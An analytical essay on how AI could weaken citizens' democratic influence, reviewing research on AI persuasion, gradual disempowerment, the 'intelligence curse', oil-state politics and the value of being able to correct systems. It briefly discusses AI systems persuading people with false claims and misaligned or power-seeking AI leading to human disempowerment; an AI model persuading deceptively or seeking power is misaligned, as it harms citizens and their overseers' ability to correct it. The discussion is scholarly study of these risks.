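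In Sahoo's model, an institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining ability each year and has about 6% left after 15 years. Sahoo tries faster and slower rates of loss, and the ability always collapses eventually. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so it guarantees this result for any institution that keeps delegating. If training restored 5% of the original ability each year, the institution's ability would settle at about 29% of its starting level, and if training restored 10%, at about 59%.

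The paper's historical evidence does not support its argument. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes the first figure as about 86% of all federal spending. That would make the total about $174 billion, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. Even with correct figures, a change that began in 2008 could not show what AGI will do.

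Sahoo therefore assumes the decline rather than showing it. Some of the steps are plausible, since people do lose skills they stop using. Sahoo suggests measuring how often officials challenge AI recommendations, but they might challenge fewer because the systems have improved. A better test would be to insert known errors into the recommendations and see whether officials catch as many as they used to.

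### Influence over what people want

Voters could understand a technology and still have little power if someone else had shaped what they wanted from it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes called this kind of influence the third dimension of power. The first is winning open disputes, and the second, which Bachrach and Baratz had described, is keeping issues off the agenda. Lukes argued that the most effective use of power may be to prevent people from having grievances by influencing what they believe and want.

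It is hard to prove that people's opinions have been manipulated, because contented people and manipulated people may say the same things. Lukes suggested looking at what people do when the pressure on them eases. Without such evidence, anyone could dismiss opinions they disliked as manipulated. Public opposition to AI grew during 2026 even though AI companies owned many of the products people used to find information, so the companies do not seem to have had much success in making people like the technology.

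They may still be able to change opinions on other subjects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

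| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion contest | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. Many then had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by about four points.

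AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote almost 300 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

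The fourth experiment gave participants £1 and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. AI raised about 21 pence more per person than the control conversation. Canvassers whose firm had fundraised for the charity for years raised about 7 pence more than the control.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers surveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect any effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

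One conversation therefore does little to shape what people want, in Lukes's sense. But a campaign needs the effect to last only until election day, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations have a larger or more lasting effect. Campaigns would find it hard to get these results outside an experiment, because participants were paid for their attention and most voters would ignore a long political message from a stranger.

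Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if AI persuasion works in campaigns, it could give more power to the companies that own the models, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. It could also help small campaign groups that cannot afford professional persuaders.

### How AI could help people understand policy

AI models' ability to explain a lot quickly could also make voters better informed. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed reduced their belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Costello and others later found that models could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether voters become better informed depends partly on what the people who build and run a model tell it to do.

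Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. This is good evidence that chatbots can inform people, but democracy gains little if they mostly replace searches that would have worked equally well. They could help more by reaching people who would not otherwise have looked for the information.

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook that describes many other uses. For example, AI could put official documents into plain language, or help someone turn a bad experience with a public service into a clear argument. Other proposed tools would check facts, summarise public comments and point out contradictions. The ideas are sensible, but the introduction gives little evidence that they have improved what citizens know or what governments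 do.

Legislators could use AI to compare bills, summarise evidence and check claims by lobbyists. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. The law was short, so the other councillors could read and judge it for themselves. They would struggle to do that with a thousand-page bill, which would put them closer to the position of the Ming emperor.

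AI advice is also less useful to legislators when they are regulating the company that supplies it. A member of Congress who asked an OpenAI model how much a safety law would cost OpenAI could get a good answer, but she would need an independent way to check it.

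## If states no longer need their citizens' work, taxes and military service

Citizens who know little about a technology can still refuse to work, pay taxes or fight. Every modern government needs its citizens' work, taxes and military service, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content even between elections. AI could weaken that reason. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* argues that such a change in the balance of power between citizens and those with power over them would be more fundamental than the effects of political bots, which democracies have so far survived.

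### Explicit and implicit control

The best-known version of this argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The paper divides people's control over the state into an explicit part, elections, and an implicit part, which comes from the state's dependence on its citizens to do the work, pay the taxes, and staff the army and the civil service. A government that let its schools collapse would eventually have a less skilled workforce, lower tax revenue and worse officials, even if no voter complained.

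People who carry out a government's orders can refuse them. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A government with automated soldiers and police would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation could remove the implicit part of citizens' influence, which comes from the state's need for their work, taxes and military service, while elections continue as before. This could happen without anyone planning it. A tax office replaces clerks with software because it costs less, an army buys drones because they spare soldiers' lives, and a finance ministry collects more from AI companies as their profits grow. Each decision may be sensible and even popular, but together they would leave citizens relying on elections alone to make the government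 listen, which they have never had to do before.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a largely sympathetic critique, accepts that people could lose control without any AI system deliberately seeking power. It argues that these scenarios still require misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people did not intend, and that they are much less worrying than AI that does seek power. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough. They have the better case on the narrower question of citizens' influence, because officials would have less reason to care what voters think even if the government's AI systems followed officials' instructions perfectly.

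### Becoming richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people lose influence compared with AI systems and the institutions that run on them, though they may live better than ever. In the absolute kind, people can no longer reliably meet even their basic needs.

To illustrate the economic version, suppose an economy produces $100 and workers receive $60 of it. AI then doubles output to $200, and workers receive $80. Their pay has risen by a third, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 40%, which also reduces their share of the spending that guides what companies produce.

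Wages could plausibly rise while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) presents a model in which this can happen, and its estimates for twelve industrialised economies suggest that technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages in all of them. The model assumes competitive markets, so it is less reassuring if labour's share falls because a few AI companies can charge high prices. According to the paper, a falling labour share could also threaten the stability of democratic governments if workers own little of the capital.

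Rising wages are poor evidence that citizens have kept their influence. But a smaller share of income does not prove that they have lost it, because each adult still has one vote whatever they earn.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be permanent, and argue that it could even end in human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that such a claim must show both that people would lose meaningful influence and that they would permanently lack any realistic way to regain it, and that more automation alone shows neither. A population that still elects its legislature has at least one possible way to regain influence, unless the legislature can no longer get anyone, or anything, to carry out its laws.

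### How losses could reinforce one another

People often use one kind of influence to make up for the lack of another. When markets produced dangerous factories, voters demanded safety laws. When governments ignored racial discrimination, churches and newspapers helped change public opinion, and customers boycotted bus companies. Kulveit and colleagues worry that economic, cultural and political influence could weaken together, so that none could make up for the loss of the others.

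On this account, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and governments that depend on those companies for growth become reluctant to restrain them. (Governments already depend on private investment in this way, but they still need workers.) AI systems also write more of what people read and act as companions to more of them, so they may affect what people consider normal or worth protesting.

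*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the cultural part of the argument valuable. Ideas that made a society unable to feed or defend itself have tended to disappear along with the society, so cultures had to keep people alive and economically productive. Once machines do the work, a culture could survive without keeping people alive and productive.

Losing one kind of influence can also prompt people to resist further losses. People who lose their jobs may become more politically active, and higher unemployment would probably make AI a more important election issue. In 2026, local opposition to data centres grew while investment in them was rising fast. Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses of influence could reinforce one another, but they do not estimate how strongly, so it is unclear whether one loss would speed up others or provoke a correction.

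### The Intelligence Curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), but they concentrate on money and compare AI with oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil, so it depends little on taxing its citizens and has little financial reason to invest in them. Drago and Laine argue that the same would be true of a state that got most of its income from AI.

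Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year on training that raises wages by $50 billion. If it takes 30% of wages in tax, it gets back $15 billion, so the training more than pays for itself. If AI did most of the work, the same training might raise wages by only $10 billion. The government would get back $3 billion and lose $7 billion.

Drago and Laine think this curse could be stronger than the one that affects oil states. Oil gives a government another source of income, but the government still needs officials and soldiers, and eventually it has to plan for when the oil runs out. AI could replace the officials and soldiers too, and it would not run out.

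Drago and Laine are more hopeful about democracies than Kulveit and colleagues are. They expect people to stay in charge of the most powerful organisations at least for a while, so they mainly fear that a small group will neglect everyone else. Strong democratic institutions could prevent this by making officials share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues fear that even the people in charge will gradually lose control, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

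The training example leaves out that states pay for many things that never earn the money back, such as nursing care for people with dementia. Financial incentives influence what governments do, but voters would not necessarily let a government close schools because they no longer brought a financial return.

### How much governments still need their citizens

These arguments about states no longer needing people are all forecasts. In the fiscal year ending in September 2025, individual income taxes provided about 51% of US federal revenue, and payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and part of Medicare, provided about 33%. Taxes on company profits provided about 9%.

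Some income tax comes from dividends, capital gains and business profits rather than work. If wages account for 60% of income tax revenue, taxes on work provide about 64% of federal revenue, or $3.3 trillion a year. To replace that at the current 21% tax rate on company profits, AI would have to generate about $16 trillion a year in extra profits, roughly what all American employees now earn in wages and benefits. Even at a 50% rate, AI would have to generate about $6.7 trillion, well above the current profits of all American companies.

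| What the government needs | The United States now | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Work | More than 150 million people have jobs | AI and robots that do most jobs more cheaply than people |
| Taxes | Income and payroll taxes provide about 84% of federal revenue | AI profits large enough to replace taxes on wages |
| Military service | About 1.3 million people are on active duty | Forces that a small staff can supply, repair and command |

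Drago and Laine suggest that the curse would be taking hold if rich countries began to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as some states depend on oil. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, while taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's tax revenue in 2022. The United States is not close to that level of dependence on AI companies.

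AI has affected some workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare jobs where AI can do much of the work with other jobs. In August 2025 they reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. The gap has grown since, but they have not found widespread job losses. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or working hours up to 2024.

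This evidence covers only a few years of a fast-changing technology, so it is a poor basis for predicting 2040. But it does show that any loss of influence over technology so far must have other causes, such as low salience, lobbying or preemption.

### War, taxes and the right to refuse

Some historical support for the argument comes from research on how European states developed. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers built modern states largely to fight wars. Armies needed money, food and men. Subjects resisted handing these over, so rulers often had to bargain, and some of the bargains produced rights and representative assemblies. Charles I of England governed for eleven years without a parliament, but he summoned one in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots.

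The people who gained most from such bargains had something the ruler could not easily seize. Merchants could hide their money or move it abroad, so rulers who depended on them had to offer more in return. Russian rulers had fewer merchants to tax and relied on landlords who forced peasants to work and supply recruits. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* cites serfs in the Russian Empire as an example of people who, unlike voters in a democracy, had no say in the political order of their state. Yet the Russian state badly needed the serfs' work, taxes and military service.

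A government's need for people gives them power only if they can refuse to provide what it needs, so workers could lose influence long before AI replaces them. If a railway could run its trains for a month without drivers, the drivers' union would lose most of the leverage it gets from striking, even if the railway kept employing every driver for the rest of the year.

Democracy was rare for most of recorded history. After Rome became an empire, democracies were for a long time no more than local governments or minor regional powers, according to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*. Military service seems to have helped some people win the vote. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to most women over 30, in 1918, after a war that relied on millions of conscripts and on women in munitions factories. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was still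 drafting young men to fight in Vietnam.

But Americans aged 18 to 20 kept the vote when the draft ended two years later, and Britons kept theirs when conscription stopped in 1960. People may keep a right for different reasons than they gained it. These cases are only a partial test, because both countries still needed volunteers for their armies and nearly everyone else to work and pay taxes.

### What oil did to democracy

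Oil states offer a more direct comparison, because some of them fund most of their spending without taxing their citizens. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) describes three ways oil revenue could protect a government. The government can keep taxes low, so that fewer people demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also buy support with jobs and benefits, and prevent the growth of independent groups, such as business associations, that might oppose it.

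Ross tested the link between oil and democracy with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He rated each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and allowed for income, religion and other factors. A country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

Oil's effect on democracy depended on how rich a country already was. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that found a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. He calculated that its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points over five years if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. This fits his observation that oil had no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

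Ross's evidence on taxes is too weak to support the argument about AI. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes did tend to be more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Ross's measure also combines taxes on wages with taxes on company profits. A state funded entirely by taxes on AI companies would get the same score as one funded by taxes on workers, so his results cannot show whether switching from taxing workers to taxing AI companies would harm democracy.

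### The dispute over the resource curse

Ross mainly compared different countries, and countries with oil may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. He reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2007) compares oil and mineral producers with similar neighbours and with their own past before they became major producers. Its data on government revenue go back as far as 1800 for Iran and 1814 for Norway. When Venezuela discovered oil in 1917, it was poor and authoritarian, much like Colombia, which found very little oil until decades later. If oil had done great political harm, the two countries should have developed very differently afterwards. Across its cases, the paper found that reliance on oil or minerals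 made countries neither more nor less democratic.

Their method excluded Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, two of the countries that the theory of the rentier state best describes. To see whether oil changed a country, they needed a record from before it became a major producer and some variation in its political system. Both countries were already major oil producers at independence.

Andersen and Ross replied that the effect began only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began collecting much more of the income. When they allowed for this change, they found a harmful effect in Haber and Menaldo's own data. In a later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reports that authoritarian countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies from 1960 to 1979. After 1979, those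 without oil were almost three times as likely to do so.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used three measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of them. On balance, the research gives good reason to think that oil has helped some dictators stay in power since about 1980, but not that it does so everywhere.

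It is less clear whether oil weakens countries that are already democratic, which is the more important question for AI. According to Ross's 2015 review, some researchers found that oil made democracies more stable, others found no such effect, and a few found that it helped rich democracies with strong institutions but damaged poorer ones.

Studies within countries come closer to the case where people keep the vote but lose influence. Ross lists seven studies of places with at least partly democratic elections, including parts of Brazil, India and the United States. In all seven, oil money or similar windfalls helped local politicians stay in office longer. In Brazil, larger transfers from the national government were also associated with less educated candidates for mayor. When the transfers rose by 10%, corruption found by auditors rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

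Longer terms might mean voters were pleased with the extra spending, but more corruption suggests they also had less control over officials. One possible reason is that people watch public money more carefully when they think of it as their own. In a field experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, which Ross also describes, a treatment based on taxation led people to monitor their officials more closely, while one based on windfall income did not.

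### How closely AI resembles oil

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, repeats the comparison with rentier states and cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty". That description is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, the figure was still 109.

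Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that oil-rich rulers provide more welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Omanis did well materially but could not choose who ruled them, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. If Eibl and Hertog are right, automated police could give a government less reason to be generous by removing the threat of revolt.

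Oil income and AI income also reach governments differently. Ross takes a widely used definition from the economist Hazem Beblawi, in which a rentier state receives money directly from foreigners and only a few of its people help earn it. AI companies are private and sell much of their output at home, so the money reaches shareholders first and the state has to tax it. Only the part of the definition about few people earning the money might fit an automated economy well.

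Private ownership of AI could make the outcome better or worse for citizens. Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal studied five oil-rich countries of the former Soviet Union and concluded that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. That is mildly encouraging where AI is privately owned. But a government that gets most of its revenue from a handful of companies may listen to them rather than to citizens. According to Ross's 2015 review, Kevin Morrison's research links non-tax government revenue to lower taxes on elites in democracies.

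Norway is the usual example of a democracy that avoided these problems. It puts its oil revenue into a public investment fund, which by 2025 was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. *Resolving the automation paradox* treats Norway as a counterexample to the fear that income from capital must undermine democracy. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest, capable civil service before it found oil, so other countries may not be able to copy it. But many rich democracies already have such institutions, and would have them before AI replaced most workers.

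Norway's success is weaker evidence about full automation than either side suggests. If oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, much of the other 70% comes from people who work. Norwegian unions can still call strikes, and the government still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers. Norway shows that citizens can control a large source of unearned public income while the state depends on them, but no democracy has had to maintain that control without such dependence.

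### Pensioners and other people outside paid work

Pensioners do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet democratic governments treat them well. According to the Manhattan Institute's *The Overextended Retirement State*, people aged 65 and over made up 17% of the US population in 2020. They received 66% of spending on entitlements, which include pensions and health care, but paid only 11% of direct taxes. If governments looked after only the people who paid for them, they would not spend money this way.

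Voting is an obvious explanation. According to an article in Political Quarterly, older people are more likely to vote than any other age group and have their own economic interests. Because they live on savings and other assets rather than wages, they have a reason to prefer low inflation even if it means more unemployment. According to another article in the same journal, the evidence is too mixed to conclude that Britain runs its economy for the old. That article also describes pensioners' prosperity as a political achievement and points out that welfare states do not exist only to make the economy more efficient.

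Government payments can increase people's influence. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell showed that older Americans became much more politically active as Social Security grew. The programme gave them more money, more free time and a benefit to defend. The same could happen to people who lost their jobs to AI and lived on a public income, although they would first need to win that income.

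Unemployed people usually get less generous and less secure benefits than pensioners, although neither group works. There are fewer unemployed people than pensioners, they vote less, and most hope to be out of work only briefly. This comparison supports the view that votes matter even when the voters don't work. But many voters also think pensioners have earned their benefits through decades of contributions, and people who had never worked could not make that claim.

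Working citizens also help to protect pensions, because most have parents and most expect to retire themselves. In 1995 French rail workers and other public employees went on strike for about three weeks against changes to their pensions, and the government dropped the changes. But in 2023 the government raised the retirement age from 62 to 64 despite months of strikes and protests.

Pensioners also rely on working people to make their votes count. Officials count the ballots, judges settle disputes, and the police and army obey whoever wins. If a government lost an election and refused to leave, pensioners could not remove it alone, but civil servants and soldiers could stop following its orders. In a heavily automated state, this protection would depend on whose orders the machines followed. A government could design them to obey only the president, or to obey the courts and the certified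 winner of an election, perhaps more reliably than people do.

Pensioners are good evidence that a large group can keep its influence without working, as long as most other adults work. Their example cannot show what would happen if nearly everyone were in the same position.

Kuwait comes somewhat closer. Oil provides about 90% of the government's revenue, citizens pay no income tax, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Kuwaitis nevertheless elected a parliament that questioned ministers and for years blocked a public borrowing law the government wanted. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Oil money may have made that easier, but emirs had suspended parliament twice before, and Kuwaiti voters had never had the power to choose their ruler.

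## Whether the loss is wrong if results are good

Kuwaiti citizens still have free health care and untaxed incomes, although the emir has suspended their parliament. Someone who cares only about how well people live may see little wrong with the suspension. By the same reasoning, if companies use AI well, voters who cannot influence them may have lost nothing important.

In a November 2025 interview on the American programme 60 Minutes, Dario Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI, and that he had always favoured regulation. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

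A year later, in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, an article for the conservative news site Townhall, Bolt (2026) argued that there was nothing wrong with this. In Bolt's view, society should not put innovation to a vote, because people's fears would stop progress, and the free market is a form of democracy anyway.

### A hospital system that voters cannot correct

Suppose a company's AI system decides how soon each patient gets surgery in every public hospital in a country. Fewer patients die while waiting than when doctors drew up the lists, and outside researchers find no bias against any group. The company's managers are honest and competent. But the health ministry has let its own scheduling staff go, and no other supplier could take over quickly. Parliament can change the priorities by law, but if the company refused to comply, the hospitals could not manage without it.

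Citizens here still vote and get good results. But like the average citizen in Gilens and Page's study, they would get the same results even if they wanted something different.

### Judging the system by its results

Markets reflect what people want, as Bolt says, and unlike a yes-or-no vote, they can also reflect how strongly people want it. Suppose 60 people in a town would each pay $10 to keep a technology out, and 40 would each pay $100 to have it. A vote would block the technology, although its supporters would pay a total of $4,000 to have it and its opponents only $600 to keep it out. If the town allowed the technology and the supporters gave each opponent $20, everyone would be better off than if the vote had blocked it.

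But what people will pay also depends on how much money they have. A poor patient in severe pain may offer less for an early operation than a rich one in mild discomfort. In the example, the ministry buys the system, so the patients are not the company's customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. Loan applicants have the same problem, because the bank chooses the software that scores them. Bolt's argument works best for products that people choose for themselves and that affect few others.

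A different argument for ignoring voters is that they do not know enough. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares an electorate to a jury. A defendant has a right to jurors who understand the case and weigh the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under laws that ignorant or irrational voters chose. He is open to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. In one version, elections continue but only people who pass a competence test may vote. David Estlund, who introduced the term "epistocracy", takes seriously the possibility that defenders of democracy have no good answer to it.

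Epistocracy would take away some people's formal power, so it goes further than political disempowerment. But if ignorance can justify taking away someone's vote, it could also justify letting that vote count for less on matters such as ranking surgical patients, which few voters know how to do.

Brennan's argument supports the company less than it might seem to. If people have a right to competent decisions, they also need some assurance that the company is competent, and its engineers may know little about surgery even if they know software well. The example assumes that the system works well, but in a real country somebody would have to keep checking that it does.

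Majorities can also block useful technology. In 2013 voters in Portland, Oregon, refused for the fourth time to add fluoride to their drinking water, although dentists' and doctors' organisations recommended it. If this was a mistake, it probably did less harm than it would have in the 1950s, because most toothpaste now contains fluoride.

Harm to minorities is a more serious worry. In 2009 Swiss voters banned the building of new minarets, with 57.5% in favour. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* warns against a "homogenizing" kind of democracy, in which people assume that the majority knows the right values and pressure everyone else to conform. A majority that controlled the hospital system might move immigrants or smokers down the waiting list.

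Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues against giving more people a part in more decisions about AI. He argues that there is no demand for legitimacy for wider participation to meet, and that it would duplicate what existing institutions do. It would also take time and money, which creates new injustices, since a mother with two jobs, for example, will rarely get to a hearing on waiting lists. He adds that wider participation would create new moral oversights and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that make people call for it.

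He wants the administrative and executive parts of government to become more democratic, and does not conclude that companies should decide. The change he wants is impossible in the hospital example, because the ministry can no longer do anything about the lists. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but identify eight common, plausible-looking arguments against it that rest on misconceptions.

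Results are also harder to judge than the example suggests. Fewer deaths is a clear gain, but a system that ranks patients must also weigh severe pain against years of life, and a long wait against an urgent need. Medical data can't show how much each should count. In 1990 officials in Oregon ranked treatments for the state's Medicaid programme with a formula based on cost and benefit, which put capping a tooth above removing an infected appendix. The officials saw that their measure of a good result was wrong only after a public outcry, and they then abandoned the formula and reordered the list.

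### Reasons to value influence in itself

Companies often talk about democratising AI, but they can mean several things. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes wider access to AI, wider participation in building it, a wider distribution of its profits, and public influence over its governance. These goals can conflict. If the public wanted to restrict access to a dangerous model, following its wishes would make it harder to widen participation in building AI. The hospital company could treat every patient for free and share its profits with the whole country without giving citizens any influence over the lists.

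Amodei has said that influence matters whatever the results. In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should sometimes hand decisions to superintelligent AI. He replied that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Rejects AI Governance for Human Control*. He was writing about government by AI, but the same principle would count against the hospital system and many decisions that AI companies now make alone. Philosophers have given at least three reasons why the principle might be right.

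Thomas Christiano bases his case for democracy on equality. People disagree about what their society should aim for, and in his view society treats them as equals only if each has an equal say in choosing those aims. In *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital* (2010), he argues that private companies must therefore cooperate with the aims of a democratic assembly, within limits, even when it costs them some profit. A company can fail to do this while obeying the letter of the law. If parliament told the hospital company to shorten waits in poor regions, for example, it would be wrong for the company to merely redraw the regions so that the averages improved.

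Christiano writes that companies' willingness to use their power can violate equality. He does not object to their simply having more power than other people. If a company would readily change its priorities when parliament asked, he would have little to object to, even though parliament could not force it to.

Philip Pettit would still object. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. For Pettit, people are free only if nobody has power over them that they cannot check. The patients depend on the managers' goodwill, and new managers might have less of it. Pettit's theory explains why people might resent even a benevolent company, but he needs to specify which possibilities of interference make people unfree. Almost any large group could mistreat a smaller one if its members chose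 to, and no law can remove that possibility entirely.

Niko Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, argues that democracy is justified because it helps to make a society in which nobody ranks above anybody else, and that this requires an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. He denies that democracy is justified by giving people what they want or letting them govern themselves. The hospital managers have power over their neighbours' lives, and their neighbours have no comparable power over them.

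*Democracy and Social Equality* argues that unequal political power leads to social inequality only in some circumstances. If the managers wait for surgery on the same lists as their patients and treat every patient with respect, it is hard to say that the patients are social inferiors, although they might reasonably want more than respect.

Kolodny's account also has trouble if even the managers lose control. If the system updates itself and no person can alter it, nobody has more influence than anybody else, so no one ranks above the patients. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, accepts that common objections to rule by the competent may not apply to AI, but objects that such rule denies a people the chance of "collective moral achievement". Citizens who argued their way to fair waiting lists would have accomplished something together, which they would not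 have done if a machine had given them the same lists. That loss is real, but it is a weak reason to prefer a system under which more patients die.

### How much influence, and over what

| View | How much influence citizens should have | Over which decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Only results matter | As much as improves results, which may be none | Those that voters would improve |
| Christiano | An equal say | The aims of society, with experts free to choose the means |
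| Kolodny | As much opportunity as anyone else has | Political decisions, and private power that people cannot easily escape |
| Pettit | Enough, shared equally, to check those in power | Any power to interfere in people's lives |

None of these views requires a vote on every model or waiting list. They disagree more about decisions companies make before a product exists. *Obsolete's Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that for a technology as important as Amodei expects AI to be, a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build it at all. Anthropic once helped gather the views of about 1,000 Americans on the principles its Claude models should follow, but the company decided what to do with the answers. The article calls such exercises little more than "market research".

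Christiano's distinction between aims and means supports part of this criticism. Whether a country should try to build machines that replace most human work is a question about aims, while how to train them is mostly a question about means. But the distinction is often unclear. For example, the weight the hospital system gives to pain looks like a technical setting, but it determines whose suffering counts for more.

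Voters also leave many decisions to the people they elect, which is a problem for anyone who thinks democracy requires equal power. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives good reasons to prefer elected governments to monarchs and oligarchs, but is hard to reconcile with the wide freedom officials have between elections. Kolodny replies that people do not become inferior to those they appoint, any more than a client becomes inferior to her lawyer.

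In *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, Ingham (2021) finds this reply inadequate. He imagines a slave whose dead owner's will allows him to choose his next master from a list. The choice does not make the slave his new master's equal. Ingham concludes that citizens need equal arbitrary power, meaning power to decide things according to personal preference. An elected minister can have more power than other citizens without having more arbitrary power, if laws, courts and the next election constrain her.

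If Ingham is right, Cooper's question to Amodei was incomplete, because who can overrule a chief executive, on what grounds, and how soon matters more than whether he was elected. An election would not make an AI company democratic if the winner could then do as he liked.

Citizens who delegate a decision have not lost power if they can take the decision back, but a legal right to do so may not be enough. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, and Parliament can reclaim that power with an ordinary law. Reclaiming it from the European Central Bank would require all 27 members of the European Union to agree to change a treaty.

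Practical obstacles can protect a company as well as a treaty can. Suppose replacing the hospital system would delay 10,000 operations. The company could then safely ignore any complaint that mattered less to voters than those delays. If the ministry kept a trained staff and a second supplier, the delay might fall to 500 operations, and the company would have to take many more complaints seriously. We can therefore measure how far citizens have really delegated a decision by asking how much they would lose by reversing it.

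### Keeping the means to correct mistakes

Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to keep the system open to correction, because good results may not last. The company could change owners, or a new treatment could make its priorities outdated.

Suppose parliament can correct one version of the hospital system but not another. Politicians sometimes make the priorities worse, so the correctable version saves 10 fewer lives a year, or 200 over 20 years. Now suppose a serious fault might appear after ten years and kill 300 people a year. Parliament would need a year to correct it, during which 300 people would die. In the version that nobody can correct, the fault would last for the remaining ten years and kill 3,000 people.

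The power to make corrections would save 2,700 lives if the fault appeared, so keeping it saves lives on average if the chance of a fault is above 200 / 2,700, or about 7.4%. If political interference caused 100 deaths a year instead of 10, the chance would have to be above 74%. The argument is therefore strongest where faults are likely, serious and slow to become visible, and where voters or politicians rarely make things worse.

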